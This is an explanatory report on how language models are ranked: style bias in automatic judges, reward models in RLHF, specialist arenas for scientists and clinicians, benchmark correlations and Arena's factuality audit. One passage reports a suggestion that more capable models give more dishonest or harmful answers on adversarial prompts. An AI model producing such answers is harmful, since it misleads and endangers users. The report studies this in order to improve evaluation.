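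Studies that alter only the presentation of an answer confirm that it can sway automatic judges. Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, compared five judges and found that style affected their verdicts far more than the order of the answers did. This bias mostly favoured markdown over plain prose. Llama and two Gemini models favoured longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral on length. When one answer had been cut off, all five usually chose the complete one, with accuracies between 88% and 100%, so they could detect missing content at least when the omission was obvious.

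A newer result is less favourable to GPT-4o. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University in which researchers rewrote answers to change their presentation. GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases when an answer became a comprehensive list, and in 36.6% when the researchers changed its length. Some reversals may not be mistakes, because a rewrite can also add or lose content. Even so, a judge that reverses its choices this often is unlikely to correct voters' bias towards length and lists.

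### Judges tested on correct answers

To test whether judges and reward models can recognise a right answer, Frick and colleagues took prompts from five existing benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. Four models answered each prompt 32 times, and a program marked every answer right or wrong. The researchers left out most prompts on which nearly all the answers were right or nearly all were wrong. They then paired a right and a wrong answer by the same model to the same prompt, and had the judges and reward models choose between them. Because one model wrote both answers, a judge could not identify the right one from the model's usual style.

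The table shows how often each chose the right answer. Guessing would give 50%. The two Claude and GPT judges used Arena-Hard's instructions.

| | Knowledge | Mathematics | Science | Code | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 77% | 79% | 59% | 68% | 62% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 86% | 63% | 54% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 81% | 57% | 54% | 56% | 63% |
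| Rule based on length alone | 48% | 50% | 48% | 31% | 52% | 46% |

As a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was quite good at mathematics but did little better than guessing on code. With the same instructions, it reproduced the Chatbot Arena ranking with a correlation of 96.7%. A judge can therefore agree almost perfectly with the crowd's ranking while hardly being able to tell a working program from a broken one. This is probably because the 20 models in the ranking differed in many ways at once. A strong model usually writes clearer answers and makes fewer mistakes, so a judge can rank it above a weak one without finding the mistakes.

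The pairs were deliberately difficult, and the judges date from 2024. Later models are much better at programming and would probably score higher. But the answers they judge have also improved, so the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

For questions with a checkable answer, the last row weakens the objection that style control may penalise longer answers for being more thorough. In these pairs, length did not predict correctness in four of the five subjects, and in programming the rule chose the wrong answer more than two times in three. The objection may still hold for explanations and advice, where a reader may reasonably value the extra detail even if a shorter answer would also be correct.

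### Preference, correctness and training

Developers also use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model's errors can therefore affect the answers as well as their scores. Frick and colleagues created a collection of tests called Preference Proxy Evaluations to find out which better predicts whether this training will work, the reward model's agreement with human votes or its ability to recognise correct answers.

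The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B nine times, using a different reward model each time. The original Llama model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Chatbot Arena. The reward model picked the best of the 16, and a program picked another from lower in the reward model's ranking. Training then made answers like the first more likely and answers like the second less likely. In September 2024, the researchers put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena for six days, along with three ordinary Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes.

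The best of the nine scored 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the original model. By Arena's formula, it should win about 55% of decisive votes against the original. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, but within the margins of error. The choice of reward model therefore mattered, and some popular ones did not visibly improve results with voters.

Agreement with individual human votes was the best predictor of these scores, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 77% for their evaluations. Correctness predicted the scores less well. The average share of right answers chosen, calculated from the published results, has a Pearson correlation of about 0.60 with the nine Arena scores. The researchers' explanation is that people do not always prefer the correct answer.

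This difference is weak evidence because it comes from only nine models. The standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.77, and about −0.11 to 0.90 for one of 0.60. The team also tried many measures in many categories, and the best of a large set will usually look somewhat better than it is. All nine runs used the same small model and training method, so the result may not apply to other models or methods.

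How closely a reward model reproduced Chatbot Arena's ranking of 20 models had almost no relation to the score of the chatbot trained with it, which is reason for caution about relying on rank correlations. Frick and colleagues suggest that a ranking compresses too much information. During training, the reward model has to choose between answers that one chatbot wrote to the same prompt, so knowing that GPT-4 usually beats a small model doesn't help.

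The experiment also favored preference measures over correctness measures, because votes decided which trained model had done best. A reward model that made the chatbot more accurate but less appealing to voters would have counted as a failure. When the researchers repeated the analysis with style-controlled Arena scores, agreement with human votes predicted the outcome slightly less well, while the correctness measures did just as well as before. Agreement with human votes may therefore have been a good predictor partly because both sets of voters shared a taste for length and formatting.

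## Rankings made by specialists in their own fields

The graduate students who rechecked Chatbot Arena's battles judged answers to strangers' questions on all kinds of subjects. Since 2025, several teams have opened voting sites where scientists or doctors judge answers in their own field. Other teams ask professionals to compare a model's finished work, such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides, with a colleague's. Specialists should notice errors that Arena's visitors miss. But these studies also use different tasks from Arena's, so a different ranking does not necessarily mean the public was wrong.

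### Voting sites for scientists and doctors

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where researchers ask about the scientific literature, for example what makes large RNA molecules hard to characterise for use as drugs. The site finds up to 30 relevant passages in published papers and gives them to two models, which each write an answer with citations. Another language model then puts both answers into the same plain format, so that headings and bold type can't sway the vote. The first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications. The site is now open to anyone, with a filter for suspicious voting patterns.

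By 11 January 2026, SciArena had 20,832 votes and ranked 38 models. OpenAI's o3 led with 1,151 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with 1,126 and GPT-5 with 1,123. The order of these three is uncertain because Opus had only 341 battles, giving it a margin of error of about 37 points. The downloadable version of Llama 4 Maverick came 37th, while Meta's specially tuned version had reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Rankings for single fields are even less certain. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in healthcare, but it had only 215 battles across all four fields.

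On MedArena, only clinicians can vote. They sign in through Doximity, a professional network for doctors, or enter an official provider number. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians between March and November 2025. The clinicians asked questions from their practice, such as which oral antibiotics to give a pneumonia patient who is going home. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking led the published table with 1,128 points, and GPT-4o was second with 1,103. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 865, ahead only of a model with very few votes. By Arena's formula, GPT-4o would win about 80% of decisive votes against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of these models were outdated by the time the ranking appeared.

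*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) had 105 computer science researchers compare proposals for new research. Each system had to propose a new method using only the titles and abstracts of the works that a real paper cites. After more than 6,000 votes, GPT-5.1 was first with 1,294 points. AI-Researcher, an agent that has a model draft several ideas and select one, was second with 1,277 when it used DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek V3.2 without an agent scored 1,100, higher than four other agents built on it. The procedure around a model can therefore affect its score as much as the choice of model does.

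An overlapping team ran *LitReview Arena*, where 105 researchers compared scientific literature reviews written by people and by AI systems. The human drafts won 696 of 904 decisive matches against AI systems. GPT-5.2, the best system, scored about 220 points below the human drafts, so it would win about 22% of decisive votes against them. Chatbot Arena has no human competitor, so its scores cannot show whether even the best model is good enough.

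Some of the organisations behind these sites have an interest in the results. SciArena's operators include the research institute Ai2, whose model Olmo 3.1 came 29th. Google, which has several models on the list, paid for part of the work. One of MedArena's authors works at Doximity. The MedArena ranking leaves out Doximity's assistant, DoxGPT, because other programs can't connect to it.

### Professionals who compare finished work

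For a test called GDPval, OpenAI collected assignments that professionals in 44 occupations had based on their real work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that these professionals had 14 years of experience on average and that an assignment takes them about seven hours. A model receives the instructions and source files and has to produce the document, spreadsheet or slides. Another professional from the same occupation then ranks the model's work against a human expert's without being told which is which. Each comparison took over an hour, while the median clinician on MedArena took 55 seconds.

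OpenAI tested seven models on 220 assignments, with nine comparisons for each model on each assignment. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and the graders judged 47.6% of its products as good as the human expert's or better. A result near 50% means professionals found the model's work roughly equal to a colleague's. The figure dates from 2025, and current models would probably score higher, since OpenAI's models had improved steadily from one to the next in these tests.

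OpenAI has an obvious interest in this test, although a competitor's model won it. The models did not all work under the same conditions. Claude ran in its ordinary app, which could create files, while OpenAI's models had web search and could run code. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, since Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Every assignment came with complete instructions, which real work rarely does, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that the model they tested did worse when they left out some of the context.

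HealthBench, another OpenAI test, uses specialists earlier in the process. Physicians write criteria for a good answer to each health conversation, and a language model checks whether an answer meets them. In the ibuprofen example, one criterion might require the warning about blood pressure, and even a friendly answer would lose points for omitting it. Developers can then test new models without asking the physicians again. But an answer gets no credit for a good point the physicians did not foresee, and the language model may apply a criterion wrongly.

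Language models have also replaced the professional graders in some versions of GDPval. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with professionals 66% of the time, compared with 71% between two professionals. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses Gemini 3 Pro as the judge in its version, GDPval-AA. GPT-5.2 led that ranking with 1,428 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 1,399 and GLM-4.7 with 1,185, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three smaller models agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of GDPval comparisons, slightly more often than professionals do. This doesn't show that the models would agree with professionals, because they may all make the same mistakes.

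### How far specialists agree

| What specialists compared | Two specialists agree |
|---|---|
| Answers about scientific literature (SciArena) | 82% |
| Finished professional work (GDPval) | 71% |
| Research proposals (Ideation Arena) | 57% |

Small differences between these rates mean little because the studies may have counted ties differently. But the gap between 82% and 57% is large, and differences between the tasks could explain much of it. A researcher can check whether a cited paper supports a claim, but can't know whether a research idea will work until someone tries it. When SciArena's researchers judged the same answers again after at least two weeks, they gave the same verdict 94% of the time, so carelessness doesn't explain most of their disagreements.

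The 57% agreement is low, since chance alone would produce about 41% given how often Ideation Arena's voters chose each answer or a tie. Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, a measure that corrects for chance much as kappa does. This is hard to reconcile with the 57% figure, because 57% agreement with the published share of ties allows an alpha of at most about 0.39.

Yet the ranking was stable. When the team recalculated it using votes from a random half of the researchers, the average Spearman correlation with the full ranking was 0.98. This is partly because the full ranking includes the votes from each half, but also because individual disagreements cancel out over many battles.

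Zhao and colleagues also checked votes from SciArena's open site. Of the 133 votes they felt able to assess, they considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% defensible and 9% wrong. Surge AI's staff had disagreed with 52% of the Arena votes they read, but the methods differ too much to compare the two results directly. Asking whether a given vote is reasonable will turn up fewer errors than picking a winner independently and counting every mismatch. The SciArena reviewers were also checking their own platform.

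Automatic judges predict specialists' choices only moderately well. On SciArena, the best judge, o3, agreed with the researchers in 65% of decisive battles. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that scientific questions are unusually hard to judge, but in the study by Frick and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with Chatbot Arena's ordinary voters at nearly the same rate, 67%. On Ideation Arena, the best judge reached 73% for overall quality but only 65% for feasibility, where it had to recognise plans that sound plausible but would not work.

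### Detail, clarity and accuracy

Specialists might still choose an answer for its detail or layout. Wu and colleagues examined the 153 votes in which clinicians had explained their choice. About a third of the explanations mentioned depth and detail, about a fifth accuracy, and about a tenth references or current guidelines. According to the paper's abstract, clinicians cited clarity of presentation more often than accuracy, but in the detailed results accuracy ranked second, ahead of presentation.

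These explanations do not show that clinicians value detail over accuracy. If both answers are medically correct, a doctor has to choose between them on other grounds. Detail can also be medically important. One clinician preferred an answer because it covered what to do if the patient had psoriasis. Some voters also caught errors that few Arena visitors would notice. One rejected both answers about a microscope image, partly because one model had mistaken brain tissue for liver.

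Formatting influenced clinicians' votes. In MedArena's style correction, bold text counted in an answer's favor, with a weight of 0.63, while lists counted against it, at −0.40. Both estimates are rough because they come from few votes, and the two effects are hard to separate because answers with bold text often contain lists too. Wu and colleagues conclude that style does not drive the ranking, since scores with and without the correction correlated at 0.96. But the correction moved GPT-4o ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and reduced its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 237 points to 178, so about a quarter of that lead may have come from style.

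SciArena's citations give the clearest sign that specialists read differently. Zhao and colleagues had a language model check whether each citation supported the claim beside it, and estimated how citations affected votes. They compared the results with those from Search Arena, Arena's leaderboard for models that search the web. In these estimates, a positive weight means voters favoured answers with more of the feature.

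| Feature | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Number of citations | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Citations that do not | −0.15 | 0.27 |

Voters in Search Arena rewarded citations almost equally whether or not the citations supported the claim. The researchers who voted in SciArena preferred answers with sound citations and marked down the others. Length also influenced them less, although SciArena's uniform format may have made the answers more similar in length.

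Ideation Arena's voters could check less, because they were not allowed to look anything up. When two systems had similar scores, voters preferred the longer proposal in 53% to 59% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. Correcting for length changed the overall quality ranking considerably, and the corrected ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.84 with the original. Highly ranked proposals contained formulas, algorithms and plans for experiments, and the scores for overall quality closely followed those for specificity. Nobody carried out the experiments, so the votes cannot show whether the more specific ideas were better.

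Appearance mattered to GDPval's graders as well. Claude Opus 4.1 came first and did particularly well on layout, although GPT-5 was more accurate. OpenAI then prompted GPT-5 to check its work and inspect the layout. This removed black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt also covered the correctness of the content, so better formatting may not explain the whole gain. But layout is a reasonable criterion for professional work, because a client would send back a report full of black squares even if the calculations were right.

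### A representative public and a paid one

Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for studies, built a ranking called HUMAINE to represent the public better than Arena's self-selected visitors do. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Prolific recruited them by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and the researchers weighted the results to match census data. Participants chose their own topic, had to send at least three messages and earned £9 an hour. All three authors work at Prolific, which benefits if developers come to value representative samples.

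Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age affected the ranking more than ethnicity or politics did. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

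Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since many lower-ranked models were too close to separate. Chance is less likely to explain why age had the largest effect. The study used fewer age groups (three) than ethnic or political groups, so each age group had more data and its rankings should have been steadier. An older or younger group of voters could therefore change Arena's rankings too.

HUMAINE's participants also compared models on individual qualities. They called a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely give people a chance to judge safety. A large, representative sample does not solve that problem, and it probably does not reveal factual errors that participants lack the knowledge to notice.

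Scale AI, which sells human-labelled data to AI developers, runs a ranking called SEAL Showdown, based on votes from its network of paid contributors. In early March 2026 it listed 26 models, with GPT-5.2's chat version and Gemini 3 Flash sharing first place. Voters generally preferred versions that answer without long reasoning. GPT-5.2's chat version ranked 10 places above its reasoning version, and for GPT-5 the gap was 16 places. Four of the five Claude models on the list also ranked higher without long reasoning. Waiting time or a more technical tone might explain this, but the ranking doesn't include voters' reasons.

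### The orders side by side

Arena released the full history of its leaderboards in April 2026, so anyone can compare another ranking with Arena's from the same date. For Scale's SEAL Showdown, a close match in date is the Arena list of 8 April 2026, reproduced in the bank MUFG's *AI Weekly 4 10 Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026). Eight models between 17th and 40th place on the Arena list also appear on Scale's, some with different settings.

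| Model | Arena, 8 April 2026 | SEAL Showdown, early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 26 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 31 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 11 |

Arena's list includes GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, while Scale's includes them at medium effort. Arena's Gemini 3 Flash used minimal thinking. Many newer models appear only on Arena's list, so the relevant comparison is the order within each column.

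Spearman's rho between the Arena and SEAL Showdown rankings of the eight models is 0.52, a figure calculated from the two lists because neither company published one. With so few models, the 95% interval is very wide, from about −0.29 to 0.90, and the models' narrow range of quality probably lowers the correlation. Gemini 2.5 Pro differs most, ranking sixth of the eight on Arena and second on SEAL Showdown. Arena voters ranked Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 higher with thinking switched on, while Scale's contributors ranked both higher with it off.

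SciArena and SEAL Showdown have 12 models in common, so the rankings by SciArena's researchers can be compared with those by SEAL Showdown's paid members of the public. SciArena turned on thinking for models where it was optional, so the Claude rows use SEAL Showdown's ranks for the thinking versions.

| Model | SciArena, January 2026 | SEAL Showdown, early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 | 22 |
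| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 10 | 22 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B (July 2025) | 15 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28 | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37 | 25 |

The same calculation gives a rho of only 0.18, with an interval from about −0.44 to 0.68. Much of the disagreement comes from o3 and GPT-5, and rho rises to 0.52 without them. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 of o3's battles, mostly in engineering, and found that o3 explained the cited papers in more depth and used more precise technical terms. Scientists may value this style more than people who want a quick answer to an everyday question. But the scientists also judged different questions, with source passages supplied and formatting removed, so the gap does not measure the effect of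 expertise alone.

The task probably explains some of the other large differences too. GPT-5.2 was 40th on Arena in April 2026, one place below GLM-4.7. On GDPval-AA, where it ran at an even higher reasoning setting, it was 243 points ahead of GLM-4.7, enough to win about 80% of decisive comparisons. A language model judges GDPval-AA, so specialists' knowledge cannot be the direct cause of this gap. The test requires finished documents and spreadsheets, and a model can be good at producing those without being pleasant to chat with.

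Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in HUMAINE and joint third on SEAL Showdown, but last of the nine systems on LitReview Arena. Four of the other systems could work in several steps as agents, but Gemini also ranked below the four that, like it, worked without an agent. Gemini 3 Flash ranked above GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.7 on Chatbot Arena, but the computer scientists in Ideation Arena placed it below all three.

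None of the leading models on Arena's text leaderboard of November 2026 appears in the published tables of SciArena, MedArena, Ideation Arena or SEAL Showdown. A hospital choosing between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 would therefore find no clinicians' votes on either model in MedArena's results, and would have to rely on the public's votes or run its own comparison.

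## Tests with known answers and checks of factual claims

Specialists who compare two answers can still favour the better-looking one. A test with an answer key removes that risk. If Arena's voters mostly reward correct answers, the models they rank highest should also do well on such tests. Since 2024, researchers have found everything from no agreement to very strong agreement, depending partly on which models and tests they compared.

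### Two conflicting figures from 2024

*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared several tests with Chatbot Arena's ranking for English prompts. The Spearman correlation was 0.56 for MMLU, 0.37 for GPQA (a set of 448 graduate-level science questions) and −0.15 for Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. *Project MPG* (Spangher, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a rank correlation of 0.85 between Chatbot Arena and MMLU.

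The two MMLU results could reflect the same underlying agreement, despite seeming incompatible, because both come from very few models. The p-values in *Project MPG* correspond to 12 models. *Auto-Arena* describes a set of nine, but nine models without ties can't produce its reported correlation of 56.36%, since the nearest possible values are 55.00% and 56.67%. Ten models can, so the tests in that comparison may not all cover the same set. By the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.56 with ten models has a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.88, and one of 0.85 with twelve models has an interval from about 0.53 to 0.96.

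Perlitz and colleagues found a Kendall correlation of 0.76 for MMLU. This usually corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.9, which supports the higher figure.

Each of the 2024 papers also used its figures to promote a new test. Spangher and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, report that their short test follows Chatbot Arena more closely than MMLU does. Their test has the higher Pearson correlation with Arena (0.92 compared with 0.77), but MMLU has the higher rank correlation (0.85 compared with 0.69).

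### Which tests follow people's preferences

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) covers far more tests, but uses the preferences of paid annotators instead of Arena votes. More than 2,000 annotators compared the answers of four Llama 2 chat models with those of GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations. Most correlations between the models' results in these comparisons and their scores on 160 tests and parts of tests were strongly positive.

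Four models are too few to support conclusions about individual tests. They can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a test that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the annotators' order exactly. Among 160 unrelated tests, about seven would match by chance. The four models were also small and large versions of the same system, so any two abilities that improve with size would correlate. Schaeffer and colleagues find only three underlying dimensions in their correlations, but three is the maximum possible with four models.

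The researchers found some exceptions. On safety questions and on prompts designed to elicit dishonest or harmful answers, models with higher test scores tended to do worse with the annotators. The researchers suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety evaluations may be poor. Results on open questions had almost no correlation with test scores, which surprised the researchers because some of the tests consist of such questions. With four models, these exceptions could also be due to chance.

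*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen et al., 2025) compared 60 models' results on 44 tests with Chatbot Arena scores. Models that were good at general comprehension and at questions from specialist fields tended to rank higher with voters. Results on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, correlated strongly with the votes, while those on GPQA, a science test, correlated only weakly. Most of the open models in the study were small, and small models of that period often did little better than guessing on GPQA. The weak correlation may mean that the test was too hard to rank these models, rather than that voters are indifferent to scientific knowledge.

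Test results seem to agree better with votes when the test covers what the voters ask about. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compares tests in three languages with votes from a separate arena for Basque. Average results on the Basque tests had a Spearman correlation above 0.80 with the votes. The correlation was positive but not statistically significant for the English tests, and there was none on average for the Spanish tests. BertaQA was the exception among the English tests. Its questions are about local Basque culture, and its results correlated with the votes about as well in English as in Basque. The subject of the questions may therefore have mattered as much as their language.

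In medicine, *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) found that scores on multiple-choice exams correlated moderately with Chatbot Arena scores, and more strongly among larger models. The paper's explanation is that larger models write more coherently and that voters without medical training may reward fluent answers even if they are imprecise. The correlations are consistent with this, but also with larger models knowing more medicine and voters noticing.

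Agreement was much weaker on a task that few visitors ask a chatbot to do. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what happens when a company changes something, and checks their forecasts against the known outcomes of real changes. Among 11 models, the LMArena text ranking put 60% of the 55 pairs in the same order as their forecasting scores did (a Kendall correlation of 0.20). Ranking the models by price put 67% of pairs in the right order. Five of the models had nearly equal forecasting scores, so no ranking could have predicted their order reliably. But across 12 models, scores on the benchmark's simulated cases had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with scores on the real ones, so a suitable test could detect the remaining differences.

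### One ability behind many tests

Tests of very different subjects usually rank models similarly. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the results of leading and smaller models on 12 tests, covering subjects that included scientific knowledge, programming and professional work. Across the 96 model configurations with complete results, the average Spearman correlation between two tests was 0.79. A single general factor, the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variation, accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a comparable figure of 75% for 156 models on 10 tests. The two analyses are not fully independent, because both use results from the firm Artificial Analysis.

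A simple calculation shows why this general ability produces high correlations over a wide range of models but lower ones among the leaders. Suppose that two tests each depend on general ability and on a skill of their own, and that the two separate skills are unrelated. If the tests have equal variances, then

correlation = G / (G + S)

where G is the variance due to general ability and S is the variance due to each test's own skill. If G is 80 and S is 20, the correlation is 0.80. Now suppose that the best models differ from each other only a third as much in general ability, but just as much in the separate skills. G falls to about 9, S stays at 20, and the correlation drops to 0.31.

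Random error in the scores has the same effect, but S here consists of real differences between models. One leading model may know more chemistry while another explains things better, so a science exam and Arena's voters could rank them in opposite orders without either result being wrong. Maimon and colleagues describe two models with Chatbot Arena scores of 1,322 and 1,316 that had very different strengths across 44 tests. By Arena's formula, the first would win only 50.9% of decisive votes against the second.

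In Zhu's data, release date alone explained about half of the variation in the general factor, because newer models tend to be better at everything. When he removed the effect of release date, the general factor's share of the variation shared by the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The leading models at any given time are often released only months apart, so the part of the correlation due to release dates does little to predict their order. Zhu also tried to predict each model's result on one test from its results on the other 11. With the best-fitting methods, three factors gave slightly better predictions than one, but another type of method gave the opposite result.

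Even a very strong general factor does not guarantee that any two tests agree. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor explains 90% of the variation in five tests, yet the correlation between a programming test and MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, is only 0.04. Some correlations in the paper rest on as few as five models, so the true figure could be much higher.

### How Arena checks factual claims

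Exams test models on questions that researchers chose, but in July 2026 Arena began checking answers that models had given its own visitors. It added a factuality setting, off by default, to its text and search leaderboards. The setting combines the votes with the accuracy of the claims in each answer. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* defines a factual claim as one that is true according to verifiable information from credible internet sources.

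Arena describes the process in these steps:

1. It draws a random sample of battles.
2. It splits both answers into single claims.
3. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies, but "The current president is doing a good job" does not.
4. Several search agents, AI systems that look for evidence online, estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims whose truth it has already established. After a successful adjustment, about 80% of the claims given a probability of 80% should be true.
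5. It averages the probabilities for each answer and compares the two averages.
6. It fits one set of scores to the votes and the factuality results together.

Step 5 produces a fractional result, much like AutoEval's fractional votes:

A's share of the factuality result = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p_A − p_B)/T))

Here p_A and p_B are the average probabilities for the two answers, and T determines how much a given difference counts. Arena sets T so that the factuality results vary as widely as the votes. Because many votes give one answer a full win, the curve probably must be fairly steep, which would make a moderate difference in accuracy count as almost a full win.

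If neither answer contains checkable claims, only the vote counts. If only one does, the factuality result is a draw when its claims are true overall and a loss for that answer when they are false overall. A model that avoids making checkable claims therefore never loses on factuality, and Arena relies on voters to penalise answers that avoid errors only by making no claims.

To combine the two kinds of result, a program looks for the scores that minimise

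(1 − w) × misfit with the votes + w × misfit with the factuality results

plus a small penalty that keeps scores from becoming extreme. The weight w is 25%. Suppose that model A receives 55% of the votes against model B but only 40% of the factuality results. With just these two models, and ignoring the penalty, the combined share is the weighted average of the two percentages.

| Weight of factuality | A's combined share | A's lead in Arena points |
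|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.0% | 35 |
| 25% | 51.3% | 9 |
| 50% | 47.5% | −17 |
| 100% | 40.0% | −70 |

A stays narrowly ahead at the default weight of 25%, but B would lead at any weight above one third. Arena says 25% is enough to keep inaccurate models from the top while still respecting preferences, but no measurement shows that 25% is more correct than 35%. Visitors can't change the weight, although Arena's method would allow it. Arena has published graphs of the scores at different weights.

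How much factuality should count also depends on the use. Someone who wants a story for a child may not care about it at all, while someone asking about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets would probably want it to count for much more than a quarter.

### Two million claims

Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. It found at least one checkable claim in 76% of the text battles and 88% of the search battles. Text answers contained five claims on average, of which 87% were true. Search answers contained nearly ten, of which 89% were true.

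These averages still imply many errors. A text answer with five claims at 87% accuracy contains 0.65 false claims on average. If errors were independent, about half of such answers would contain at least one, but errors probably cluster in difficult answers, so the real share may be lower. A search answer with ten claims at 89% accuracy contains 1.1 false claims on average. Its claims are slightly more likely to be true, but it contains more errors because it makes more claims.

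Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference scores and factuality scores, and it describes the two as largely independent. The post doesn't report how often visitors preferred the less accurate answer in a battle, which would be the most useful figure for judging the votes. Arena could calculate it from the same data, since every audited battle with checkable claims has both a factuality result and a vote.

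Arena uses only graphs to show how much individual models moved, but it describes the pattern by developer. As the weight of factuality rises, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models gain points or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models lose points or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall heavily. Most open models fall too, but Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview of Tencent's Hy3 do not.

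Newer versions were not always more accurate. Among Google's models, the Gemini 2.5 series still had the best factuality scores. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was the most accurate Opus model until version 4.8. The Grok 4.1 series was much less accurate than an earlier Grok 4, although later versions improved. OpenAI was the only developer whose flagship models became steadily more accurate.

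Most of the models that voters rank highest lose points as factuality is given more weight. When two measures are only weakly correlated, the models at the top of one will usually be closer to average on the other. The same would happen if Arena combined its votes with any other weakly related quality, such as speed. The drop therefore doesn't show that voters like false claims or that developers sacrificed accuracy to please them.

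### What the fact-checkers can miss

Arena's method continues a line of earlier research. UMass Amherst's *PhD Thesis Defense* announces a thesis by Yixiao Song that includes VeriScore, a program that, like Arena's method, extracts only verifiable claims and checks them on the web. Human annotators preferred VeriScore to the earlier methods FActScore and SAFE in 93% of cases. Its verdicts also closely matched GPT-4's, but that is weaker evidence of accuracy because both could accept the same false claims.

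Arena's search agents could have this problem too. Suppose that 90% of one model's claims and 86% of another's are true. If the agents accepted half of the second model's false claims, perhaps because they had learned the same errors in training, its measured accuracy would rise to 93% and it would overtake the first. Searching for evidence should make such mistakes rarer, as long as the web pages are correct. Arena's adjustment keeps the probabilities accurate on average, but the agents could still be too lenient with one model and too strict with another. The post does not report their error rate for individual models or subjects.

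A claim can also be hard to classify even with a search engine. Arena's help page gives "The Eiffel Tower is 330 meters tall" as an example of incorrect information, but the tower has been that height, including its antennas, since a new antenna was added in 2022. Older sources give 324 metres, so a checker could judge the claim true or false depending on which page it found. Arena calls its checking "very pedantic" and warns that it may not match what people find useful.

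The average treats every claim as equally important. In the ibuprofen example, the friendly but false answer might include nine true statements about dosage and side effects and one false claim that the combination is safe. Its accuracy would be 90%, higher than the average for text answers, although the one error could harm the visitor. Adding more true statements would raise the figure. An answer with more errors can also score higher if it is longer, as when one with two errors in 20 claims is compared with one with a single error in five.

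Omissions don't count against an answer. If the friendly answer had left out the warning without calling the combination safe, it would have made no false claim. It could then have tied with the correct answer, or beaten it if the search agents were slightly less certain about the warning than about the dosage.

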